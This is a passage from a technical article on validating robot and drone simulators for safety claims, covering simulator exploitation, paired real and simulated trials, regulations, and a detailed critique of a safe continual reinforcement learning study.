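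New simulated flights reveal when a checkpoint scored well by luck, but they repeat any error in the simulator's physics. Training exploits such an error more than choosing from a fixed list of controllers does, because the learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy towards whatever raises the simulated reward. If violent commands earn more reward because the simulated motors respond instantly, the policy will learn to use them.

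Kunapuli and colleagues trained a quadrotor controller without simulating motor lag, and it apparently learned abrupt commands that need instant motors. The test that exposed the problem was also a simulation, so it shows how a policy can exploit missing physics but doesn't measure how much performance would drop on a real drone. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that jerky movements may be optimal under an idealised flight model, but they strain real rotors and reduce control.

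As a result, the simulator tends to be least accurate in the conditions that training pushes the policy toward. Motor lag hardly matters in gentle flight, because the commands change slowly and the rotors keep up. A developer could compare simulated and real gentle flights, find almost no difference, and then train a policy that reverses its commands every 20 ms. The competition's seven test controllers may have had a similar limitation. The agreement between their simulated and real results didn't guarantee that a controller tuned for speed in the simulator would be as fast on the real system.

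In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested one policy in its training simulator, in a more detailed simulator and on a real drone. The drone had to fly through a swinging frame with a 25 by 80 cm opening.

| Setting | Flights | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 1,000 | 99.3% |
| More detailed simulator | 100 | 81% |
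| Real drone | 10 | 80% |

The failure rate was 0.7% in the simpler simulator and 19% in the detailed one. The real drone failed in two of ten flights, which is close to the detailed simulator's rate, but with so few flights the 95% interval for the real failure rate is 6% to 51%. In both failures, the drone flew too low and hit the bottom edge of the frame. Bianco and colleagues think errors in the simulated dynamics are a plausible cause, but they can't separate them from sensing errors or the effects of different starting positions.

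The controller's performance could drop between the simulators because it exploited errors in the first one or because the task is harder in the second. To help separate these explanations, a tester could also run a controller that nobody had tuned in either simulator. If its performance fell by a similar amount in the second simulator, exploitation couldn't be the main cause.

### The right order with the wrong rates

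A simulator that understates variability can rank controllers correctly and still be badly wrong about how often they fail. Suppose the drone's closest approach to the wall in each flight follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of breaking the 0.5 m limit is then

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In this invented example, the simulator has the correct mean for each of three controllers but a standard deviation of 8 cm instead of the real 12 cm.

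| Controller | Average closest approach | Simulated violation rate | Real violation rate | Real rate divided by simulated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.80 m | 0.009% | 0.6% | 70 |
| Middle | 0.75 m | 0.09% | 1.9% | 21 |
| Bold | 0.70 m | 0.6% | 4.8% | 8 |

The simulation ranks the three controllers correctly, and the simulated and real violation rates have a correlation of about 0.98. However, all three controllers meet the 1% limit in simulation, while only the cautious one meets it on the real system. The simulation underestimates the cautious controller's violation rate by the largest factor, because its violations lie furthest out in the tail of the distribution. Real violations are eight times as common as simulated ones for the bold controller, but multiplying the cautious controller's simulated rate by eight would still give a rate that is far too low.

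A developer choosing which of two versions to keep working on needs only a correct ranking, but an operator deciding whether to fly needs the failure rate, since the safest of three controllers may still be too dangerous. The quadrotor claim limits this rate to 1%, and a ranking cannot show whether a controller meets that limit.

Even the ranking of controllers can be wrong if the simulator's errors affect some more than others. Leaving out motor lag favoured Kunapuli and colleagues' learned controller over the classical one. The competition set no limit on computing time, which favoured controllers that needed heavy computation.

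### Simulators learned from video

Some newer simulators replace the equations of physics with a neural network. The network takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates the images the cameras should record next. The policy uses those images to plan the next movements, which are fed back into the network.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, built a simulator at Google DeepMind by training the video model Veo 2 further on robot recordings. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low, so the simulator erred towards false alarms.

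The simulator also predicted which changes to a scene would do the most harm. For the strongest policy, extra objects on the table did the least harm, a new background did more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up did the most. The simulator's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the real success rates. When every policy did badly, as with unfamiliar objects, the policies were harder to tell apart.

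To test safety, Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into the images and looked for dangerous behaviour. In one scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When they rebuilt these scenes with real props, they saw the same unsafe behaviour. This is a useful way to find failures without endangering anyone, but it doesn't show how many dangerous behaviours the simulator missed.

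It is much harder to estimate the rate of rare accidents with such a simulator. Recordings of ordinary robot work contain few accidents, so the network has little data on what happens when a blade slips or a glass breaks. Many accidents also involve contact, which Choromanski and colleagues list as a weakness of their simulator, especially with small objects. In one of their videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Their episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge each video for success or failure.

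Errors in the generated video limit how low an accident rate the simulator can measure. Suppose that these errors turn 1% of safe episodes into apparent accidents, and that the real accident rate is 0.1%. On average, 1,000 episodes would produce about ten false accidents and one real one. The same 1% error would hardly matter when comparing policies that succeed in 40% and 60% of episodes, which helps explain why a learned simulator can rank policies well but measure rare events poorly.

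The policies in this experiment learned from human demonstrations on real robots, so they could not have learned to exploit the video model's errors. A policy trained inside the video model might learn to do so, for example by making movements that cause a missing object to appear.

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their review that a learned driving simulator can match recorded drives but be inaccurate once the car leaves the recorded path. It would then have to generate camera views and driver reactions that are not in the recordings. This matters for safety tests, which need the simulator to be accurate when a car swerves off the recorded path to avoid a collision.

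## Validating the simulator and combining it with real tests

A simulator that predicts a drone's battery life well may be useless for predicting how close the drone comes to a wall, so testers have to validate it for the particular claim they want to support. Lambertenghi and colleagues also call for evaluation tied to the claim in their review of driving tests. They found that only 61 of the 235 studies report measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

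### Validation in five steps

1. Name the quantities on which the claim depends. For the quadrotor, these are the closest approach to the wall in each flight and whatever determines it, such as the push from a gust, the range sensor's error at short distances and the delay between a reading and the resulting thrust.
2. Collect matched runs. Nobody can order the same gust twice outdoors, so the real flight comes first. The tester records its starting state, wind and battery level, then runs the same frozen policy in the simulator under those conditions.
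3. Compare distributions as well as averages.
4. Include runs near the safety limit.
5. State the region in which the simulator has passed these checks.

The developers will probably use some real flights to adjust the simulator's parameters. They have to validate it on different flights, because a simulator tuned to 20 flights will match those 20 better than it matches the next 20.

Comparing distributions takes more flights than comparing averages. With 50 real flights, the tester can estimate the standard deviation of the closest approach to within about 10%, enough to tell a spread of 12 cm in real flights from one of 8 cm in simulation. With ten flights, the error is about 24%, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

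*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) shows why the spread matters. It tests a small wheeled robot's controller, designed to allow for the difference between a simple model and a detailed simulator. The design let this difference depend on the robot's state and the controller's action, but assumed that the simulator had no randomness. With random variation switched on in the detailed simulator, the robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

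The makers can't learn anything about the airflow at 0.6 m from flights that stay 1.5 m from the wall. They can approach the wall in stages, holding the drone at 1.0 m, then 0.8 m, then 0.6 m, with a tether to limit damage. If the simulator's errors grow from one stage to the next, they shouldn't assume it is accurate at 0.5 m.

The validated region might cover average winds up to 8 m/s, distances from 0.6 to 2 m, speeds up to 1 m/s and a battery above 40%. The tester can check how much of each simulated flight falls inside it. If most simulated violations begin with the drone moving at 2 m/s, the estimated violation rate depends on simulator physics that nobody has validated at that speed.

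Sangeerth and colleagues describe the gap in more detail, as a function of the system's state and the controller's action. They compare the two models at many sample states, fit a function that exceeds the measured differences, and add a margin for the states in between and for the limited number of repeats. The result bounds the error in the average next state with a stated probability, so the spread around that average needs a separate check. The method would be hard to apply to a real drone because a quadrotor has 12 state variables, and ten values of each would make a trillion combinations.

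### Why matching a recording isn't enough

A common check is to feed the commands recorded on a real flight into the simulator and compare the simulated path with the real one. This bypasses the policy and the sensors, so it can't detect errors in the feedback between them. For example, if the simulator leaves out a delay of $\tau = 0.2$ s in the real range sensor, the replay can still match the real path perfectly, because the recorded commands already reflect the delay.

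The missing delay matters once a policy reacts to the readings. In a simplified model, the drone moves back towards its intended distance at a speed proportional to the deviation $x$ that the sensor reports:

$$\dot{x}(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau).$$

The deviation dies out only if $k\tau$ is below $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. A gentle controller with $k = 2$ per second has $k\tau = 0.4$ and settles. An aggressive one with $k = 10$ per second has $k\tau = 2$, so the real drone swings towards and away from the wall with growing amplitude. In the simulator without the delay, both controllers settle smoothly. Closed-loop runs with the gentle controller would barely reveal the missing delay, so the validation has to use the policy that will fly the real drone.

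Replaying commands can also make a good simulator look inaccurate. A constant error of only 0.05 m/s² in the simulated acceleration grows to a position error of 90 m over a 60-second flight if nothing corrects it. A controller that applies 4 m/s² of corrective acceleration per metre of deviation would reduce this to a steady offset of about 1 cm.

The tester can avoid this build-up by comparing one step at a time. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) does this to correct for simulator errors during training. It resets the simulator to each recorded real state, applies the recorded action and generates the next state to compare with the real one. This helps locate errors in the physics, but it doesn't test the feedback, and it requires real recordings of every variable in the simulator's state, including rotor speeds if the simulator models motor lag.

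In driving, the feedback includes how other road users react. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of simulation from the nuPlan driving dataset, one in which other road users followed fixed paths and one in which they reacted. The measure was whether the time to collision at intersections, meaning the time until impact if nobody changes course, fell below one second. Results from the two kinds of simulation had a correlation of only about 0.43, so the fixed-path results accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the reactive ones.

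### Three measures of agreement

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory error | Typical or largest distance between matched real and simulated paths | Whether the difference affects safety |
| Correlation across policies | How closely the policies' simulated scores follow their real scores | Failure rates that are wrong for every policy |
| Pass-or-fail agreement | Share of matched runs in which both pass or both fail | Rare failures, and failures with different causes |

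A 30 cm trajectory error is harmless if it is along the wall but may cause a violation if it is towards it. In the model-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues, path error and failures even ranked the test setups differently. They measured path differences with the Fréchet distance, the shortest leash that would let two walkers follow the two paths from start to finish without turning back. For the modular system on the hard layout, the distance from the real paths averaged 1.37 m in pure simulation and 1.49 m when a real car drove through a virtual scene. Pure simulation was slightly closer, but it reproduced none of the real failures. The virtual scene produced two failures, although one involved a different obstacle from the real failures and the other happened on a different part of the track.

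In the previous section's example of three quadrotor controllers, the simulator understated every violation rate despite a correlation of 0.98. A correlation computed from few policies is also uncertain. If six policies give a correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.99. Adding a policy that fails everywhere can raise the correlation without making the simulator any better at telling the good policies apart.

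Running only a few matched trials per policy adds further noise. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) therefore increased the simulated trials to 200 random starting states and found that the confidence intervals narrowed and the correlation stabilised. The extra trials reduce uncertainty in the simulated scores but not in the real success rates.

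When failures are rare, a simulator can match most pass-or-fail results from real tests and still miss most of the failures. Suppose the real drone violates its limit on 5 of 50 flights, and the simulated drone does so on only 2 of those 5 and on no others. The results agree on 47 flights (94%), but a simulator in which the drone never failed would agree on 45 (90%). The share of real failures that the simulator reproduced, 40% in this example, is more informative.

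### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

The same 50 pairs can correct the simulator's failure rate. Suppose that it gives violations in 4% of 5,000 other flights. Let $R_i$ be 1 if real flight $i$ has a violation and 0 otherwise, and let $S_i$ be the same for its simulated counterpart. The corrected rate is the simulator's rate plus the average difference within the pairs:

$$\hat{p} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{5{,}000}\sum_{j} S_j}_{4\%} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i} (R_i - S_i)}_{3/50\,=\,6\%} = 10\%.$$

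The 50 real flights alone give the same 10% estimate because the simulator's violation rate was 4% in both the pairs and the 5,000 flights. If the simulator had instead reproduced four of the five real violations, its rate in the pairs would have been 8%, twice its rate in the 5,000 flights. That would suggest that the 50 flights had unusually difficult winds, and the corrected estimate would be $4\% + 2\% = 6\%$.

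In the original example, the gain is in precision. The differences have a variance of $0.06 - 0.06^2 = 0.0564$, so the standard error of the corrected rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0564}{50} + \frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{5{,}000}} \approx 3.4 \text{ percentage points},$$

compared with $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/50} \approx 4.2$ points for the real flights alone. Reaching 3.4 points without the simulator would take about 79 real flights, so the 50 pairs are worth 29 extra flights. More simulation would hardly help, because almost all of the remaining error comes from the 50 pairs.

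Pairing can also make the estimate less precise. If the simulator's two violations had occurred on flights that the real drone completed safely, the corrected rate would still be 10%, but its standard error would be 5.2 points. The 50 pairs would be only as precise as about 33 real flights alone, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

The approximation is rough at these counts because the correction depends on just three flights. One more flight on which only the real drone failed would raise the estimate to 12%. The formula fails if neither the real nor the simulated drone has a violation in the 50 pairs. The correction and its standard error are then zero, as if the simulator were perfect, although 50 clean real flights are compatible with a violation rate of up to 5.8%. Testers with few real trials therefore need intervals that are valid for small samples.

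### What paired trials have achieved

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) provide such intervals in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They tested a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and puts them on a plate or in a box. Each attempt scored between 0 and 1, with partial credit for grasping the object. They evaluated both a policy trained on a single task and $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot model they trained further on seven objects.

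Luo and colleagues use a related method, control variates, which also multiplies the simulator's scores by a factor chosen to reduce the error. With $n$ pairs, $k$ additional simulated runs and a correlation of $\rho$ between real and simulated scores, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results would cut the number of real trials needed by 81%, and a correlation of 0.6 would cut it by 36%.

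| Test | Pairs | Additional simulated runs | Correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues: single-task policy | 60 | 700 | 0.70 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Badithela and colleagues: $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 60 | 2,100 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Badithela and colleagues: $\pi_0$, three easier positions | 60 | 2,100 | −0.05 | None |
| Luo and colleagues: closest distance to another vehicle at intersections | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | As precise as 807 real samples |
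| Luo and colleagues: four-legged robot following speed commands | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | Almost none |

The driving result is impressive but probably hard to repeat elsewhere. The simulator rebuilt each scene from a recording of the real drive, so the positions of the other vehicles determined much of the closest distance. The average distance can also be accurate even if the simulator gets the few collisions wrong. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and doesn't cover rare, severe outcomes.

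For the four-legged robot, they trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and by their formula 145 pairs would then match the precision of 200 real trials. But pairs used to train the model can't be reused for the estimate, so the 50 training pairs offset most of the reduction in trials.

The case with no gain in the experiments by Badithela and colleagues resembles a safety test of a drone that rarely fails. In the three easier positions, $\pi_0$ had an average real score of 0.98, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict, and the differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores. A simulator also can't help to show which conditions cause real failures when nearly every simulated attempt succeeds. *CoRMA* (2026), for example, reports an assembly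 method that succeeded almost every time in simulation but in only 12.5% of real attempts to insert a peg.

The guarantee also reduces precision somewhat. For the single-task policy, the large-sample formula suggests that 60 pairs were as informative as roughly 100 real trials, but with the guaranteed intervals they were equivalent to about 80. Badithela and colleagues accept this loss because the control-variate intervals use an estimated variance, which can be too small when there are few pairs. In their checks, the control-variate intervals could become less reliable as the number of simulations grew. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a benchmark for fine manipulation, uses the same kind of paired correction with guaranteed intervals.

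The guarantee depends on the following assumptions:

- The conditions for all runs, real and simulated, are independent draws from the distribution in the claim.
- A random choice decides which conditions get a real run. If the pilot stays at home on windy days, the correction applies only to calm ones.
- The score has known upper and lower limits. Pass or fail meets this condition, while an unlimited repair bill doesn't.

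The experiments only approximate the first assumption. The paired objects came from a collection of about 120 real items, while the additional simulated objects came from a separate digital library. In the test with four starting positions, $\pi_0$ had an average simulated score of 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones. The correction therefore lowers the estimated real score from 0.83 to about 0.78. If the library's objects are harder to pick up, this change is a bias that the intervals don't account for.

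### From software to limited real operation

Between pure simulation and normal operation, engineers can replace simulated parts with real ones in stages.

| Stage | Quadrotor version | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The policy flies a simulated drone on a desktop computer | The drone's own computer, motors, sensors and real air |
| Hardware in the loop | The drone's computer receives simulated readings and has 20 ms to answer | Motors, sensors and real air |
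| Vehicle in the loop | The real drone flies in an open space while a simulated range sensor reports a virtual wall | The real sensor's errors and the airflow near a wall |
| Limited operation | The drone inspects a real wall in light wind, from a greater distance | Strong winds and short distances |

Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their review that the names alone don't specify exactly which parts are real, so a test report should list those parts. In the model-car experiment, for example, the driving software ran on a workstation in every setting, including the real one. That kept the comparison fair, but the experiment couldn't show whether the car's own computer would have been too slow.

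Hardware in the loop has to run in real time, so the earlier test of 10,000 one-minute flights would take a week on one test rig. Testers can instead run a random sample of flights on the rig to estimate failure rates, and rerun the failures found in software to see whether they recur. Vehicle in the loop makes collisions with the wall harmless, but the equipment adds delays. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the delays in their setup before using it. The simulator needed about 12.5 ms per frame, the tracking cameras updated the car's position every 10 ms, and the car received a command about every 50 ms. They recommend software tests for broad coverage, vehicle-in-the-loop tests for refining control, and mixed reality for checking perception.

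*SimFusion* (2026) automates a similar choice between driving simulators that need little compute and more detailed ones. It trains a classifier to predict when the two will agree and uses its predictions to choose a simulator for each scenario. With four simulators and three types of scenario, it found more failures than methods that used a single simulator. This is a good way to find failures, but the chosen scenarios aren't a random sample, so they can't simply serve as the pairs in the correction.

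Limited operation should test the simulator's predictions as well as the drone. Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will come within 0.8 m of the wall on 5% of flights. If the prediction is right, 100 real flights should include about five such approaches, and the chance of 12 or more is less than 1%. The operator can decide in advance to stop flying at 12 and revalidate the simulator. This gives a warning before the drone violates the 0.5 m limit. The operator should also record wind, speed and battery level to notice when flights leave the validated region.

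### What official rules ask of simulation evidence

EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a credibility assessment when a manufacturer uses simulation as evidence. The assessment covers what the simulation tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether the tools suit the vehicle's operating conditions.

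On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two sets of worldwide rules for driverless systems, under separate international agreements, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the proposal for one of them, a global technical regulation whose requirements include virtual, track and real-world testing, a documented safety case and monitoring after deployment. An amendment from June 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. This is close to the fifth validation step, stating where the simulator is valid.

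The other text, a UN Regulation on the approval of automated vehicles, was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object. A document to help manufacturers and authorities interpret both texts was still a draft in spring 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

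V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2018 standard for medical devices, ties the amount of evidence a model needs to the risk of relying on it. That risk depends on how strongly the model influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. By this standard, a quadrotor simulator would need little validation if it only helped developers choose which version to test next, but far more if its results replaced real test flights before the drone inspected a wall above a busy pavement.

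## Checking a published evaluation step by step

Readers can use the same steps to check someone else's test. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey and colleagues asked whether a controller that keeps learning can stay safe when a robot loses a leg, and still remember its earlier skills when the leg is restored. Their appendix has enough detail to recalculate some of the results.

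### Three benchmarks and eight methods

| Benchmark | What changes | Cost at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | Loses and regains its front or back leg, in eight phases of a million steps | 1 if faster than 3.21 m/s |
| Crawling robot (Ant) | Loses and regains both front or both back legs, on the same schedule | 1 if faster than 2.62 m/s |
| Robot arm | Closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three, with two million steps for each | Tilt in degrees of a coffee mug that stands in the way |

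Plain PPO, which ignores cost, is the baseline. Three methods come from safe learning: constrained policy optimization (CPO), PPO-Lagrangian, and CPPO-PID, which adjusts the penalty on cost with a classical feedback rule. Two come from continual learning, which tries to preserve earlier skills. Experience replay mixes stored data from earlier phases into each update. PPO+EWC uses elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the training loss for each earlier phase:

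$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2 .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight of the policy network, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value at the end of the earlier phase, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the policy's choices in that phase depended on that weight. The penalty keeps important weights near their old values and leaves the others free to change. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

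Coursey and colleagues added two methods of their own. Safe EWC is PPO+EWC with five times the cost subtracted from the reward. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but protects weights less if they mattered in high-cost situations, so that the network can forget unsafe behavior.

Each method was trained with five seeds. In the table, forgetting is the drop in reward between leaving a condition and returning to it, divided by the range of rewards. Cost accumulates during training and is averaged over visits to the same condition. Experience replay ran out of memory on two benchmarks.

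| Method | Runner: final reward | Runner: forgetting | Runner: cost | Crawler: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 1,010 | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
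| Experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 11,209 | 79% | 126,259 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to maintain safety and retain earlier skills at the same time. They regard Safe EWC as a promising first step.

Much about the study is good. It lists its assumptions, including that changes are sudden, that their times are known and that only average cost is limited. The code is public, and the study reports reward, forgetting and cost separately. The researchers tuned five of the eight methods directly on each benchmark, with 50 trials per method, and the other three used settings from PPO or PPO+EWC. They also published the results for each condition, which makes most of the following checks possible.

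### Is the difference larger than the noise?

On the running robot, Safe EWC has an average cost of 393 with a standard deviation of 452, compared with 496 and 110 for CPO. With five seeds each, the rough standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{452^2+110^2}{5}} \approx 208 .$$

The difference is 102, about half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. On the crawling robot, Safe EWC has 312 ± 66 and CPPO-PID has 801 ± 83. That difference is 488, roughly ten times its standard error of 47, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

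Both calculations are approximate because the published deviations combine seeds and tasks. According to the appendix, each published deviation for the two walking robots is the average of three deviations, one per condition. If a seed's results in the three conditions are independent, the first ratio rises from 0.5 to about 0.8, which is still far too small to show a difference.

The results for each condition are more informative.

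| Running robot | Safe EWC: cost | CPO: cost | CPO's cost minus Safe EWC's, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 433 ± 138 | 832 ± 89 | 5.4 |
| Back leg missing | 387 ± 607 | 615 ± 201 | 0.8 |
| Front leg missing | 359 ± 613 | 39 ± 39 | −1.2 |

Safe EWC is clearly safer on the intact robot, but whether it is still safer once a leg is missing is uncertain. Its large deviations on the damaged robot almost certainly mean that one of the five training runs in each condition went badly.

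An earlier experiment by the same group gives another reason for caution. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) used the same damaged robots with different settings. With the front leg missing, Safe EWC had a cost of 17 and CPO had a cost of 630, whereas CPO had the lower cost in the 2026 results.

The same check weakens a claim about the arm. Coursey and colleagues note that CPO was nearly as successful as the methods that ignore safety, with about half their cost. But the difference in cost between CPO and plain PPO is smaller than its standard error, and CPO's average cost was higher than PPO's on two of the three tasks.

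### Low cost through inability

On the arm tasks, CPPO-PID has the lowest cost of all the methods but a success rate of only 1%, so ranking the methods by cost alone would put a useless controller first. Its cost is probably low because an arm that hardly ever reaches its goal also rarely goes near the mug.

In the button task, plain PPO succeeded every time and had the lowest average cost of any method, 4,296. CPPO-PID averaged 4,843 and succeeded in 3% of attempts. The costs vary too much between seeds to rank these two methods, but a policy can evidently reach the button and keep the cost low by not disturbing the mug much.

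The speed limit creates a similar problem for the walking robots, because a robot that stands still never breaks it. Coursey and colleagues acknowledge that a poor policy is usually safe on these benchmarks. They also attribute experience replay's low safety cost to its slow learning.

The limit comes from the speed tasks in Safety-Gymnasium by Ji and colleagues. According to *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025), the limit is half the top speed that a PPO policy reaches after a million training steps. It therefore creates a conflict between reward and cost, but it isn't based on the speed at which a robot would damage itself or hurt someone.

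A damaged runner rarely goes fast enough to exceed the speed limit. Plain PPO does not account for the limit in any of the three conditions, yet its cost falls from 20,007 on the intact robot to 1,196 without the back leg and 903 without the front leg. The phases with a missing leg, which make up half of the schedule, therefore hardly test whether a method can keep the robot within the limit. A test of safety under damage needs a limit that damage makes harder to meet, such as a minimum body height or a maximum force on the remaining leg.

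Slow learning can also lower the total cost, because it is summed over all of training. In Coursey and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the two EWC methods needed four to five million of the eight million steps to learn to crawl well. Until then, the robot moved too slowly to incur much cost. The same effect may have contributed to Safe EWC's low cost on the crawling robot in 2026.

### What the costs count

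The cost totals can't be simple counts of violating steps. An episode on the running robot lasts 1,000 steps, so a cost of 20,007 over a million steps would mean that plain PPO averaged 20 violating steps per episode, within the budget of 25 that Coursey and colleagues gave the safe-learning methods. But PPO's final reward on the intact robot, 3,892 per episode, implies an average speed of at least 3.9 m/s, well above the limit.

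The totals are probably sums of averages from the training log. They still allow comparisons between methods if every method was logged at the same intervals, but they don't show whether any method met its budget.

On the arm, the same budget of 25 is much too strict. Coursey and colleagues justify it by arguing that a tilt of 25 degrees should be fine, but the cost adds up over an episode of 500 steps. A mug that lies on its side for a single step adds a cost of 90, which exceeds the budget. A constant tilt would have to stay below 0.05 degrees. This may partly explain why PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID almost never completed the tasks.

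Safe EWC has a related problem with its penalty weight of 5, which comes from the 2025 experiment, where Coursey and colleagues divided the highest reward by the highest cost. On the walking robots, each step with a violation therefore reduces the reward by 5 points. On the arm, each step with the mug on its side reduces it by 450, so the penalty favors keeping well away from the mug even if the task remains undone.

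### Unequal terms and missing comparisons

The methods had different safety targets. The safe-learning methods could use up a budget of 25, while Safe EWC lost reward for every violation, which pushed it toward zero. Safe EWC did have a lower cost on the crawling robot, but part of the difference may come from its stricter target. Running the safe-learning methods with several smaller budgets would help show how much.

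The known change times also favour the EWC methods, which use them to determine when to save old weights. The three safe-learning methods don't use this information, and a real robot isn't given these times. Coursey and colleagues reasonably argue that losing a leg is easy to detect, but gradual wear in a joint wouldn't be.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents a method that estimates the current conditions, forecasts the next ones, and tightens its constraints when the learner may adapt too slowly. In simulated motorway merging, the method had fewer violations than one with fixed constraints. Tomashevskiy cautions that the paper's claims depend on how well the method estimates the conditions.

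The phases are also long. *V-OCBF* (2025) lists a time step of 0.05 seconds for both walking robots, so a million steps correspond to about 14 hours of movement. The benchmarks therefore measure learning over many hours, and a good score is weak evidence of how a controller performs in the first seconds after a leg breaks.

Safe EWC combines a fixed penalty on cost with elastic weight consolidation, but the study doesn't test PPO with the same penalty and no consolidation, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributes. On the running robot, adding consolidation to plain PPO left forgetting unchanged at 0.24, so the penalty alone might explain most of Safe EWC's advantage. Five more training runs per benchmark, using PPO with only the penalty, could settle this.

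In another experiment, Coursey and colleagues moved the penalty from the reward to the training loss to test where it belongs, and cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suspect that the penalty was too weak there. However, the reward, forgetting, cost and deviations all match those of PPO+EWC to the last digit. Either the table contains a copying error or the penalty had no effect, which would happen if the program treated the recorded cost as a constant when it adjusted the network. The experiment therefore can't show that a working penalty in the loss would be worse than one in the reward.

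CPO's rewards and costs on the crawling robot also match the 2025 figures exactly. The 2025 experiment used CPO settings from a software library, while the 2026 study lists newly tuned ones. The simplest explanation is that the 2026 table reuses the earlier runs. If so, the new tuning didn't affect this comparison.

The evaluation doesn't include a classical controller either. Coursey and colleagues point out that traditional adaptive control needs a known model structure and doesn't remember earlier conditions. These limits are a fair reason to study learning on a robot that loses legs, but they don't rule out a comparison. A simple filter could reduce motor torque near the speed limit, and a standard motion planner could steer the arm around the mug, since the arm receives the mug's position. All the trials took place in simulation, so they don't show whether a real damaged robot would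 behave the same way.

### Which conclusions survive

Several findings hold up. PPO, PPO+EWC and CF-EWC exceeded the speed limit far more than the methods that penalise or constrain cost, and the gap on the intact robots was much larger than the noise. CF-EWC was no safer than PPO+EWC, so letting a network forget unsafe behaviour wasn't enough to make it safe. Safe EWC had a lower training cost than the three safe-learning methods on the crawling robot, though the reason is uncertain.

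The finding that CPO forgot strongly on the running robot also looks reliable, but the safety constraint may not be the cause. CPO uses a different base algorithm from the other methods, and its network on this robot had 128 neurons, compared with 32 for PPO. CPPO-PID, another safe-learning method, forgot no more than plain PPO.

The results support a weaker version of the main conclusion. No method kept both cost and forgetting low while completing the arm tasks, but the budget and the penalty were badly scaled for the arm, so better settings might have produced a different result. There is even less evidence that methods forget how to stay safe, as opposed to how to earn reward. The forgetting measure uses only reward or success, and the main evidence about cost is a spike in CPO's violations when the arm switched to the button task.

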